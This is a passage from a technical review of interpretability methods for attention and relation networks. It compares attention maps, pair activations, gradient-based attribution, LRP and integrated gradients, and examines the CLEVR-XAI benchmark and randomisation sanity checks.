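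Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks in which a recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions before the attention step. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how strongly a tiny change in the word affects the output. The other was how much the output changed when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the attention weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

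Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. When they shuffled the weights among the words, many predictions hardly changed, even where one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the network's output was 0.01 with both. They argue that if two such different maps give the same prediction, neither can be taken as the reason for it.

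Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the network's decision changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. They also removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. In every network with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention weight did.

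Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for each text, separately from the part of the network that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce such weights. A classifier with two possible answers also reduces a long text to a single number, and many different weightings can give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that people use attention as *an* explanation, and a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

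"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. The simplest is to train the same network with its attention weights fixed to be uniform. On a dataset of newsgroup posts, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) only from 0.942 to 0.934, and the paper comments that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did matter there. Another test retrains each network from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary when only the starting point changes.

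Finally, they trained a network to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, although the weights were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found. They then handed both sets of weights to a simple network that looks at each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform ones and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter, and the alternatives mostly hadn't. (On records of anaemia patients, the alternatives did just as well.)

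The reply weakens the argument from altered weights, but it doesn't show that attention weights are faithful in general, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim that it does. Later results suggest that faithfulness varies from case to case. *CVTA* (2026) used Serrano and Smith's method on a network that predicts time series, and removing the three most attended variables made its predictions substantially worse. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested one attention mechanism for detecting faked speech under two conditions. The weights agreed with the results of interventions in one condition (a correlation of 0.62) but not in the other (−0.28, not statistically significant). The maps were equally stable in both conditions, so their stability didn't indicate whether they were faithful. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*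 (2026) recommends using attention maps to generate hypotheses and then testing these by intervening on the network.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to find out which inputs matter, since attribution methods exist for that purpose. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reaches a similar view through a mathematical analysis of a network with a single attention layer, where gradients and perturbations were more informative than the attention weights. This is a good argument against treating SARN's attention map as a map of importance, but the map can still serve the narrower purpose of showing whether the first stage found the reference object.

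### Which objections apply to SARN

The objection about encoders applies only partly to SARN. A recurrent encoder can mix information from the whole text into every word's vector, so a high weight on one position may reflect a word elsewhere. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated much more strongly with gradients, at about 0.65 on film reviews, when the encoder processed each word separately. Serrano and Smith found that decisions changed after fewer attention weights were removed when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words. SARN's convolutional layers also mix only neighbouring positions, although each cell's window is large compared with the image.

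The objection about altered weights should also be weaker here. Only one shape in a Sort-of-CLEVR image is blue, whereas a film review may contain dozens of negative words, and attending to any of them gives the same answer. If a researcher moves the weight from blue to red and leaves the question unchanged, the reference vector will have red's coordinates. The object furthest from red is orange, at 4.12 cells, so a network that relies on the reference vector for position should change its answer from red to orange. If it still answers red, it must be getting blue's position some other way. Any third answer would be hard to interpret, because in training the reference vector would rarely have matched the question so poorly.

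Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about needing attention applies fully here. An and colleagues don't report a version of SARN with uniform weights, but their baseline without pairs has no attention stage, so it gives a rough idea of how much SARN needs attention. The baseline got 67.83% on the colour of the furthest object, against SARN's 93.75%, so the reference vector probably matters a great deal for that question. The gap is much smaller for the colour of the closest object, 84.92% against 90.75%, and almost disappears for the shape of the reference object, 99.83% against 99.92%. A perfect attention map is therefore weak evidence about how SARN answers questions about the reference object's shape, because a network can answer them without any attention.

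This is possible because every cell also reaches *g* directly, so *g* receives the contents of cell 6 and the question about blue whatever the attention weights are. It can recognise the blue object there and pass its shape on to the sum. A cell with no attention weight can therefore still decide SARN's answer through the output of its own pair. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) describes a different design, which answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly. That network takes in information from the image only through a series of attention-weighted averages, so the vector of a region with almost no weight at any step can add very little to the answer.

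## Reading the summed activations over object pairs

To draw a pair map, a researcher records the output of *g* for each pair just before the network sums the outputs. An and colleagues gave *g* 128 channels, so each question produces 3,200 numbers in SARN and 80,000 in a relation network with a 5×5 grid. Summing the channels for each pair gives one activation per pair, or 25 in SARN and 625 in the relation network.

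SARN's 25 values can be laid over the image, one per cell, like the attention map. Each value is for the pair of that cell and the reference vector, so it makes sense to check the attention map first. If the attention is on the grey object when the question is about the blue one, a high value at the red object's cell comes from comparing red with grey.

The relation network's 625 values fill a table with 25 rows and 25 columns. In the worked scene, the entries at row 6, column 23 and row 23, column 6 are both for blue and red, with the cells in opposite orders. *g* may give different outputs for the two orders, but both go into the sum, so the value for blue–red is the total of the two entries. If blue and red affect four cells each, as real shapes may, 32 entries connect them.

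The table's 25 row totals would also fit on the image, but a row total doesn't identify the partner that mattered. Suppose row 0 has the value 0.39 in every column, while row 23 has 6 in the column for blue and 0 everywhere else. The totals are 9.75 and 6, so cell 0 ranks first, even though each of its pairs has a tiny activation and the pair of red and blue has a large one.

### What the maps looked like

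When the question was about the object nearest to the blue one, An and colleagues found high values in SARN's pair map at objects close to the blue object. When it was about the furthest object, the high values were near the red object, which was furthest from the blue one. A map that marked every object would not have differed between the two questions. Both patterns roughly fit the short list of required pairs, but, as with the attention maps, the paper shows only selected examples.

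The relation network's map looked much worse. In an example from the paper's appendix, pairs with cell 0, in the top left corner, had the highest activation, 9.75. The blue object was the furthest from the red one, and An and colleagues argue that pairs with cell 23 should have mattered most. Their wording suggests that 9.75 is a total over all of cell 0's partners, so it may have come from many small values, as in the example above.

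An and colleagues concluded that the relation network isn't interpretable enough to verify that its reasoning is sound, whereas SARN's reasoning is interpretable. But in this example, the relation network may have relied on pairs with cell 0, or it may have relied on sensible pairs that the channel sum didn't reveal. It named the colour of the furthest object correctly 84.17% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five other colours, so it usually had some way of finding that object. This accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right.

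The second explanation could be true simply because of cell 0's position. The cell has extreme coordinates, and part of its window lies outside the image, so *g* might produce the same fairly large output for its pairs in every image. These pairs would then come first in every table without affecting any answer, because *f* can subtract a constant. To test for this, a researcher can average the tables for the same question over many images and subtract the average from each table.

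### Why a large activation can be a small contribution

Suppose for simplicity that *g* has two channels and *f* only multiplies each channel's total by a weight. The weights for the correct answer are 0.1 and 2. Suppose also that *g* outputs (1, 4) for the right pair and (6, 0) for a wrong pair.

| | Channel outputs | Channel sum | Contribution to the answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pair | (1, 4) | 5 | 0.1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 8.1 |
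| Wrong pair | (6, 0) | 6 | 0.1 × 6 + 2 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Right pair, channel 1 divided by six | (0.17, 4) | 4.17 | 0.6 × 0.17 + 2 × 4 = 8.1 |
| Wrong pair, channel 1 divided by six | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0.6 |

In the first two rows, the wrong pair has the higher activation summed over channels but contributes less than a tenth as much as the right pair. In the last two rows, *g* divides channel 1 by six and *f* multiplies that channel's weight by six, from 0.1 to 0.6. The network still gives exactly the same scores for every image and question, but now the right pair has the higher sum.

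This kind of change is possible in any network that uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on choosing which units to remove from a network, proves a general version. Multiplying a unit's activations by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's outputs, but it can arbitrarily change a ranking of units by how much their activations vary. A ranking that also takes the outgoing weights into account stays the same.

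The same argument applies to object pairs as to units. If each of two object pairs has a higher output than the other in at least one channel, the choice of channel scales determines which has the larger sum. With 128 channels, most comparisons between two object pairs will meet this condition.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two more changes that leave a network's function intact. The first is to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Duplicating channel 1 in the original example this way raises the channel sums from 5 and 6 to 6 and 12, so the wrong pair looks twice as important as the right one. The second is to add a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weight. Such a unit could produce a bright spot at cell 0 that has no effect on any answer.

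The scales aren't random after training, which can make the channel sum a better guide. For example, a penalty on large weights leads to units whose incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large, so a channel with large outputs is less likely to have a tiny weight in *f*. This doesn't solve the problem with signs, because the output of a channel with a large weight against the answer is still counted as support in the channel sum.

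Size does matter in some networks, such as the hard attention network of Malinowski and colleagues, where even a useful cell needs a long vector to be selected. They expect training to shorten the vectors of selected cells that turn out to be less useful. Rescaling a channel in this network could change which cells it keeps, and therefore its answers. SARN and the relation network don't discard any pairs, so a pair with a small output can still be decisive.

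### When the outputs can be negative

Santoro and colleagues used ReLU in the layers of *g*, so its outputs can't be negative if the last layer also has one. An and colleagues mention ReLU only for their convolutional layers, so SARN's *g* may end without one. In that case, positive and negative channels can cancel in the sum. For example, a pair that outputs (5, −5) has a summed activation of zero, but it contributes 10 if the answer weights are 1 and −1.

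Adding up absolute values, or taking the length of the output vector, would prevent this cancellation. But neither accounts for the weights in *f*, so the problem of scale remains.

If *g* has no final ReLU, even the sign of a pair activation can be arbitrary. If *g* reverses the sign of a channel and *f* reverses the sign of its weights for that channel, the answers don't change, but the channel's high values on the map become low ones.

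The zero point can also be arbitrary, which affects scoring. In the SARN map from the earlier scoring example, red's cell had 10 out of a total of 25, or 40%. If *g* adds 1 to one of its channels for every pair and *f* subtracts 25 from that channel's total, the answers stay the same, but red's cell now has 11 out of 50, so mass accuracy drops to 22%. Rank accuracy is still 100%, so it is the safer of the two scores when *g* has no final ReLU.

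### Weighting the channels by the gradient

The obvious repair is to weight each channel by how much it affects the answer. Write *s* for the score of one answer, $g_k$ for the output in channel *k*, and $S_k$ for that channel's total over all pairs. The gradient $\partial s / \partial S_k$ is how much *s* changes per unit of change in the total, and the estimated contribution of a pair is

$$c_{ij} = \sum_k g_k(o_i, o_j, q)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial S_k}, \qquad S_k = \sum_{i,j} g_k(o_i, o_j, q)$$

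*f* receives only the totals, so an extra unit in a channel has the same effect whichever pair it comes from. The gradient is the same for every pair, so a researcher needs to compute it only once per answer. For SARN, the reference vector takes the place of $o_j$. In the two-channel example, the gradient is (0.1, 2), which gives the correct contributions of 8.1 and 0.6. The rescaling changes the gradient to (0.6, 2) but leaves the contributions unchanged.

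To find out why the network answered "red" rather than "orange", the researcher should set *s* to the difference between the scores for those two answers. A pair that adds 3 to both scores doesn't affect the choice between them.

Activation times gradient is also a common way to make heat maps for image classifiers. Draelos and Carin (2020) compared two versions of it in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies the activations at each position by the gradient at that position. The more popular Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all positions. They proved that if a classifier has only one fully connected layer after its convolutional layers, HiResCAM shows exactly what each position adds to the score, while Grad-CAM can highlight positions that the classifier didn't use.

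The two methods give identical maps when a network averages over positions before that last layer, because the gradient is then the same at every position. Summing over pairs has the same effect in SARN and the relation network, so either method can be used there.

Draelos and Carin also found that people can prefer the less faithful map. They asked online workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of a photograph and an object category. HiResCAM is exact for the classifier they used, but in 18 of the 20 categories the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the object. So the fact that SARN's channel sums look sensible is weak evidence that they are faithful.

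They argue, for the same reason, against evaluating a mapping method by how well its maps overlap with the right object, since the network may be using the background. Once a method is known to be faithful, however, poor overlap is evidence about the network. If the pairs with cell 0 in the example still ranked first after each channel had been weighted by its gradient, the channel sum would be a less likely explanation, and it would be more plausible that the relation network used unexpected pairs.

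### Where the gradient goes wrong

The guarantee that Draelos and Carin proved doesn't extend to networks that end in several fully connected layers, and *f* has three layers in SARN. With several layers, a channel's effect on the score can depend on how large its total already is. Suppose two pairs each add 10 to a channel, and *f* adds the channel's total to the score, up to a maximum of 10. The total is 20, so a small change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and both pairs get a contribution of zero. But removing both pairs would lower the score by 10 points.

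Integrated gradients, an established attribution method, handles this case better. It scales all the pair outputs up from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. In the example, the gradient is 1 until the total reaches 10 and 0 after that, so the average is 0.5. Each pair gets a contribution of 5, and these add up to the 10 points. This takes little compute here, because only *f* has to run again at each step.

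Researchers have measured the size of such errors in language models. Attribution patching uses the gradient to predict how much the output would change if a component had the activation that it has on a different input. Making the replacement and measuring the result is more accurate but much slower. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak correlation between the predicted and measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the predictions were about twice as large as the measured effects. The method still did better than a slower alternative at its main task, finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour.

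*AtP* (2024) gives two reasons the gradient misses important components. One is saturation, as in the example with the limit of 10, though in language models it occurs in the attention weights. The other is cancellation, which happens when a component affects the output by several routes whose gradients offset each other. In a relation network, a pair's output can enter *f* only through the sum, but cancellation can still happen between the units inside *f*.

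Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested the method on 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of measured effects. In the small language model GPT-2, one component ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by the gradient. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to nonlinearity in the layers after the component. In a relation network, those layers are *f*.

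Zhang and Wang's correction adds a term for curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. In its simplest form, the correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other case it raised the error from 22% to 47%, but when they applied it in five smaller steps, the error fell to 18%. They also use the curvature to calculate a reliability score, which identifies the estimates that need correcting.

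Their correction is unlikely to help with the raw answer scores of a relation network whose *f* uses ReLU. The graph of such an *f* consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere. The correction would then be zero, and even bad estimates would score as reliable. Zhang and Wang assume smooth functions, which better suits the language models they tested. Integrated gradients doesn't have this problem because it samples the gradient on both sides of a crease.

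Even a perfect estimate of this kind compares a pair's output with an output of zero, which *g* may never produce for any real pair. Pairs that include cell 0 can therefore receive large contributions even if their outputs are the same in every image. As with the channel sum, the remedy is to subtract each pair's average output over many images before multiplying by the gradient. The estimates also cover only pairs of cells, so finding the pixels responsible requires tracing the score back through the convolutional layers. The most direct check on an estimate is to delete the pair and see how the answer changes.

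### Networks with a learned weight on each pair

Santoro and colleagues suggested that attention could filter out unimportant pairs. Some networks, unlike SARN, keep all the pairs and learn a weight for each one, which a researcher can read directly.

The version closest to a relation network comes from Gulcehre, Denil and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperbolic Attention Networks*. They multiply each pair's output by a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 before adding up the results:

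$$\text{answer scores} = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

In an ordinary relation network, every weight is 1. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest reading a pair's weight as the probability that the two objects are connected in the graph the network reasons over. In the version that did best on CLEVR, the weights don't have to sum to 1, so the network can give high weights to several pairs at once. This suits questions like "which object is furthest from blue?", for which the long list contains five pairs.

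The weights improved accuracy on the relational questions of Sort-of-CLEVR, where the best version scored 99.2% and a relation network scored 96%. When *g* had only two units, the gain was about 20 percentage points. On CLEVR, the two kinds of network scored almost the same, at 95.7% and 95.5%.

A low weight is more informative than a high one. A pair with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the sum unless *g* gives it a very large output, but even a pair with a weight of 0.9 adds nothing if its output is zero. The scale of the weights is arbitrary too, since halving every weight and doubling every output of *g* would leave the network's answers unchanged. To estimate a pair's contribution, a researcher still has to multiply the weight by the output and the gradient. Gulcehre and colleagues measured their networks' accuracy but didn't test whether the answers depend on the pairs with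 high weights.

Taking the maximum over pairs instead of the sum avoids the problem of scale. In *MUREL*, Cadene, Ben-younes and colleagues (2019) built a network that answers questions about photographs by comparing regions found by an object detector, which correspond to objects much better than grid cells do. For each region, the network takes the highest value in each channel over all the region's pairs. They chose the maximum because a sum forces every region to interact with every other, which adds noise.

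Cadene and colleagues draw a map by picking the region most affected by its pairs, then counting the channels in which each partner region supplied the highest value. They draw a box on the image around any partner that did so in more than 20% of the channels. For the question "what is she eating?", the map highlights the woman's head and the donut.

Rescaling a channel doesn't affect these counts, because it changes all the candidates by the same factor. However, every channel counts equally, whatever its effect on the answer. Suppose a network with this design combined the two pairs from the earlier example, (1, 4) and (6, 0). The highest values in the two channels are 6 and 4, so each pair supplies one channel and gets a share of 50%. But with answer weights of 0.1 and 2, the wrong pair adds 0.6 to the score and the right pair adds 8. Cadene and colleagues say their maps match human intuition,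 the same standard An and colleagues applied to SARN. *Relation-Aware Graph Attention Network for Visual Question Answering* (2019) also relies on example pictures, which show the three regions with the most attention and the relations between them.

*Figure Captioning with Reasoning and Sequence-Level Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a network that writes descriptions of charts. Like a relation network, it computes an output for every pair of grid cells, and before each word it takes a weighted average of these outputs. Adding this step raised the score for detailed captions from 0.917 to 1.036 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to reference captions. Chen and colleagues generated the charts and captions by computer, and many of the sentences compare two named items, such as "Sky Blue is less than Lawn Green". The required pair is therefore known for each of these sentences.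 Chen and colleagues could have run a stricter test by counting how often the highest weights fall on that pair, but they report only the quality of the captions.

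## Tracing the answer back to the image and scoring the result

Attribution methods carry the answer score back through the whole network, including the convolutional layers, to find the pixels behind an answer.

### From the answer score to the pixels

The simplest method maps the gradient $\partial s/\partial x_i$ across the image, where $x_i$ is the value of one colour channel at one pixel and *s* is again the answer score. A common variant multiplies the gradient by $x_i$.

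Integrated gradients, which the previous section applied to pair outputs, also works on pixels. Here it starts from a baseline image $x'$ that is supposed to contain no information and changes it gradually into the real image:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The values $R_i$ add up to the difference between the scores for the two images. A pixel that has the same colour in both images gets a value of zero, whatever the network does with it.

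Grad-CAM computes its map at the last convolutional layer and enlarges it to the size of the image. It averages each channel's gradient, which didn't affect the result for pair outputs because the gradient is the same for every pair. But the convolutional layers come before *g*, so their gradients can differ from cell to cell. Suppose a channel is equally active at two metal objects, and its gradient is 1 at the one in the question and 0 at the other. After averaging, the two objects look equally important.

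Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the answer score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. Write $z_i$ for the activation of unit *i*, $w_{ij}$ for its weight to unit *j* in the next layer, and $R_j$ for the share that unit *j* has received. The basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k z_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

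This is called the ε-rule, after the small constant ε in the denominator that prevents division by zero. The α₁β₀-rule is the same except that it leaves out negative products $z_i w_{ij}$.

### LRP on a tiny layer

In a small example, a layer has two inputs, 2 and 1, and two output units without bias terms. The first unit has weights 3 and −2, so its output is 6 − 2 = 4. The second has weights 1 and 2, so its output is 2 + 2 = 4. If the answer score is the first output plus half the second, it equals 4 + 2 = 6, so the first unit has a relevance of 4 and the second has a relevance of 2.

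Under the ε-rule, the first unit passes 6/4 of its relevance of 4 back to the first input and −2/4 to the second, giving 6 and −2. The second unit passes 1 back to each input. The α₁β₀-rule drops the negative product, so the first unit passes all 4 back to the first input.

| Method | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Gradient × input | 7 | −1 | 6 |
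| LRP, ε-rule | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| LRP, α₁β₀-rule | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The ε-rule agrees with gradient × input. Adebayo and colleagues cite a result showing that this holds for any ReLU network without bias terms. The α₁β₀-rule gives the second input a relevance of 1, although setting that input to zero would raise the score from 6 to 7. A bright spot on an α₁β₀ map can therefore mark evidence against the answer.

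In a relation network, the sum over pairs is a layer with every weight equal to 1. A pair that contributes 4 of a channel's total of 10 therefore receives 40% of that channel's relevance. The pair's relevance then passes back through *g*, where it is divided among the two cells and the question vector. Each cell's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all its pairs, and this passes back through the convolutional layers to the pixels.

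### CLEVR-XAI

Arras and colleagues trained a relation network on CLEVR and used it to compare attribution methods. The network answered 93.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 95.5% for the original network. Its four convolutional layers turn a 128-pixel-wide image into a 7×7 grid, so *g* runs on 2,401 pairs of grid cells.

They scored the maps on the CLEVR-XAI questions that the network answered correctly, using the masks and the two accuracy scores described earlier. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions and 93.3% of the 100,000 complex ones correctly.

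They compared ten methods, including five that modify or combine those above. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient backwards but drops negative values at every ReLU, and Deconvnet is similar. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes its variance. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation. The table also has a row for excitation backpropagation, which is LRP with the α₁β₀-rule in every layer. The last row gives the score of a map that has the same value everywhere.

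| Method | Mass, simple questions | Rank, simple questions | Mass, large objects only | Mass, complex questions (Unique mask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
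| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Uniform map | 0.03 | 0.03 | above 0.06 | 0.05 |

LRP's 0.85 is far above both the uniform level and the score a map would get by highlighting every object equally. That score would be about 0.16, because the target object covers 428 pixels on average and all the objects together cover 2,654.

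These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and kept the one that scored highest on the simple questions. The choice matters a great deal. LRP performed very poorly with the ε-rule in every layer. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a baseline image in the dataset's average colour, but only 0.27 on both mass and rank accuracy with the black baseline its inventors used.

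The formula for integrated gradients suggests why. CLEVR's background is grey, so with a grey baseline the background pixels hardly differ from the baseline and automatically get values near zero. With a black baseline they differ a lot and can get large values. Part of the method's good score therefore comes from using a baseline that matches the background. The match can't explain the whole score, because the baseline contains no information about which objects the question is about.

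The mass accuracies also depend on how Arras and colleagues combined the three colour values at each pixel. For most methods, including LRP, the best option involved squaring them. Squaring raises the mass accuracy of maps that already have their highest values in the right place. If a map has a value of 3 on the target and 1 elsewhere, squaring raises its mass accuracy from 75% to 90%. Squaring doesn't raise rank accuracy in this way, and LRP's lead over integrated gradients is even larger on that measure.

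Grad-CAM scores low partly because its grid is coarse. Each cell covers about 330 pixels of the image, while a small object covers 189 on average, so even a map that highlighted the right cell would put much of its value outside the object. For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55.

### What the benchmark assumes

A researcher can't score a map of what the network used without knowing what it actually used. Arras and colleagues assume it used the target objects. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, identifies this as the central assumption of such tests: a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reasons.

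Using the same score to validate LRP and to check the network is circular. Suppose a researcher argues that LRP is reliable because it scored 0.85 on CLEVR-XAI, and that the relation network uses the right objects because LRP puts 85% of its relevance on them. The first argument already assumes that the network uses the right objects.

The score carries some information about both the attribution method and the network. The method receives the question only through the network, so its maps can't consistently pick out the target unless something in the network distinguishes it from the other objects. But the score can't separate the method's errors from the network's. The missing 15% could be noise in LRP or a correct record of the network using other objects.

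In an example from the paper's appendix, the network was asked for the colour of the rubber ball, which was yellow, and answered "brown". Every method in the comparison gave the ball a mass accuracy of 0.0. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network looked at a small brown cylinder instead. If so, the maps correctly showed what the network used, but the benchmark would have given them the lowest possible score. This is why Arras and colleagues exclude wrong answers. But a network can also answer correctly after looking at the wrong object, and the benchmark keeps those cases.

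In another example, the network misclassified a small red object as brown, but LRP assigned 88% of its value to that object. The network seems to have located the right object but got its colour wrong, so a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer either.

*GridVQA-X* (2026) makes the same assumption. It tests explanation methods on synthetic scenes that contain target objects, reference objects and distractors. It proves that changing the distractors can't affect the correct answer, and concludes that any method that assigns them relevance is "verifiably unfaithful". But a trained network's answer may still depend on a distractor. The proof also wouldn't carry over to a question like "which object is furthest from blue?", because moving any other object far enough away changes the correct answer.

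### The argument from colour questions

To test whether the network uses the target, Arras and colleagues repeated the evaluation on correctly answered colour questions alone, reasoning that an object's colour can only be found on the object itself. LRP scored 0.87 on these questions, against 0.85 for all simple questions. They take this result to validate their approach for every type of question.

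The first step of the argument is sound. CLEVR assigns colours at random, so a network that ignored the target object would answer colour questions correctly about one time in eight. Some of the network's evidence for these questions must therefore come from the target.

Some relevance may correctly fall on objects other than the one the question asks about. To answer "what colour is the rubber ball?", the network has to identify the rubber ball, and it might do this partly by ruling out the other objects. The benchmark would count relevance on those objects as an error.

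The argument is weaker when extended from colour questions to other questions. Shape questions are the obvious difficulty, because an object's shadow also reveals its shape, and Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their masks leave shadows out. They infer from the similar scores that the network treats all simple questions alike, but this assumes that LRP reveals how the network treats them, which the benchmark was meant to test. The other methods' scores don't show a consistent pattern. Guided backpropagation rose from 0.58 to 0.64 on colour questions, while SmoothGrad fell from 0.60 to 0.55.

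Most importantly for relational reasoning, the argument covers only the object whose colour is the answer. For "what colour is the cube behind the cylinder?", it shows that the network used the cube, but not that it used the cylinder, which is the reference object. The Unique mask contains both objects, so a map with all its relevance on the cube would get a perfect mass accuracy. LRP's 0.82 on complex questions could therefore come from a network that often ignores the reference object. Scoring the two objects separately would show whether both receive relevance.

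### Ground truth from the network's own behaviour

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid the circle by separating two kinds of ground truth. One is the set of features that determine the correct label. The other is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong ones. They measure the second by intervention:

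$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here *f* is the model's output, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the input with component $S_j$ altered or removed. Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds, and the components are parts such as the beak and the wings. The training images include birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings is not a new kind of input for the model.

Nine methods were tested on images, time series and tables of numbers, and none did well on all three. On the silhouettes, the similarity between each method's map and the ground truth was 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. LRP was not among the nine, so there is no score here to compare with its high score on CLEVR-XAI.

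The result also depends on how large the intervention is. On the tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and integrated gradients 0.64, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered a feature by only one hundredth of its range. The effect of such a small change is almost the gradient by definition, so this test favours the gradient over methods that estimate the effect of removing a feature entirely.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also examines several accepted measures of faithfulness that disagree. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) still uses rank accuracy alongside other measures. In one of its comparisons, over nearly 1,500 examples, one alternative scored 0.005 higher on rank accuracy, the other scored better on a test that adds features back in order of importance, and the two did not differ on a test that deletes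 features. A result based on only one such measure may therefore reflect the choice of measure.

### The conflict with randomisation checks

CLEVR-XAI and the randomisation checks of Adebayo and colleagues rank the same methods in nearly opposite orders. In one check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working down, and measured how much the maps changed. In another, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. They concluded that the two guided methods can't explain what a model has learned.

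On CLEVR-XAI, Grad-CAM ranked last and the gradient did poorly, while the two guided methods ranked in the upper half. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation checks are too different from the task of explaining a real prediction to give a fine-grained ranking of methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two more specific reasons. First, Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of change, including structural similarity. Binder and colleagues prove that a map of pure noise does almost as well as possible on that measure, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy, so they have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

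The second reason is that random upper layers still receive their input from trained lower layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can depend on it. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark whether the upper weights are trained or random, so part of the map will look unchanged. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and LRP predicted the effect on the output much better than the gradient did.

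Samek co-wrote both this paper and CLEVR-XAI, and he and Binder helped invent LRP, so the two results are not independent support for LRP. Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the check, that a good map should be sensitive to what the model has learned, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

The CLEVR-XAI scores count against the strongest reading of the randomisation result, which is that guided backpropagation only traces edges. If it did, its maps would be the same for every question about an image and would favour all the objects about equally. Such a map would score 0.16, but guided backpropagation scored 0.58. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found something similar with images that contained both a digit and a shape, where the maps highlighted whichever one the network had been trained to name.

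The ranking of methods on CLEVR-XAI also changes with object size. For large objects, the gradient has a mass accuracy of 0.82 and guided backpropagation 0.76, but across all simple questions guided backpropagation scores higher. So much of the gradient's poor overall result comes from small objects.

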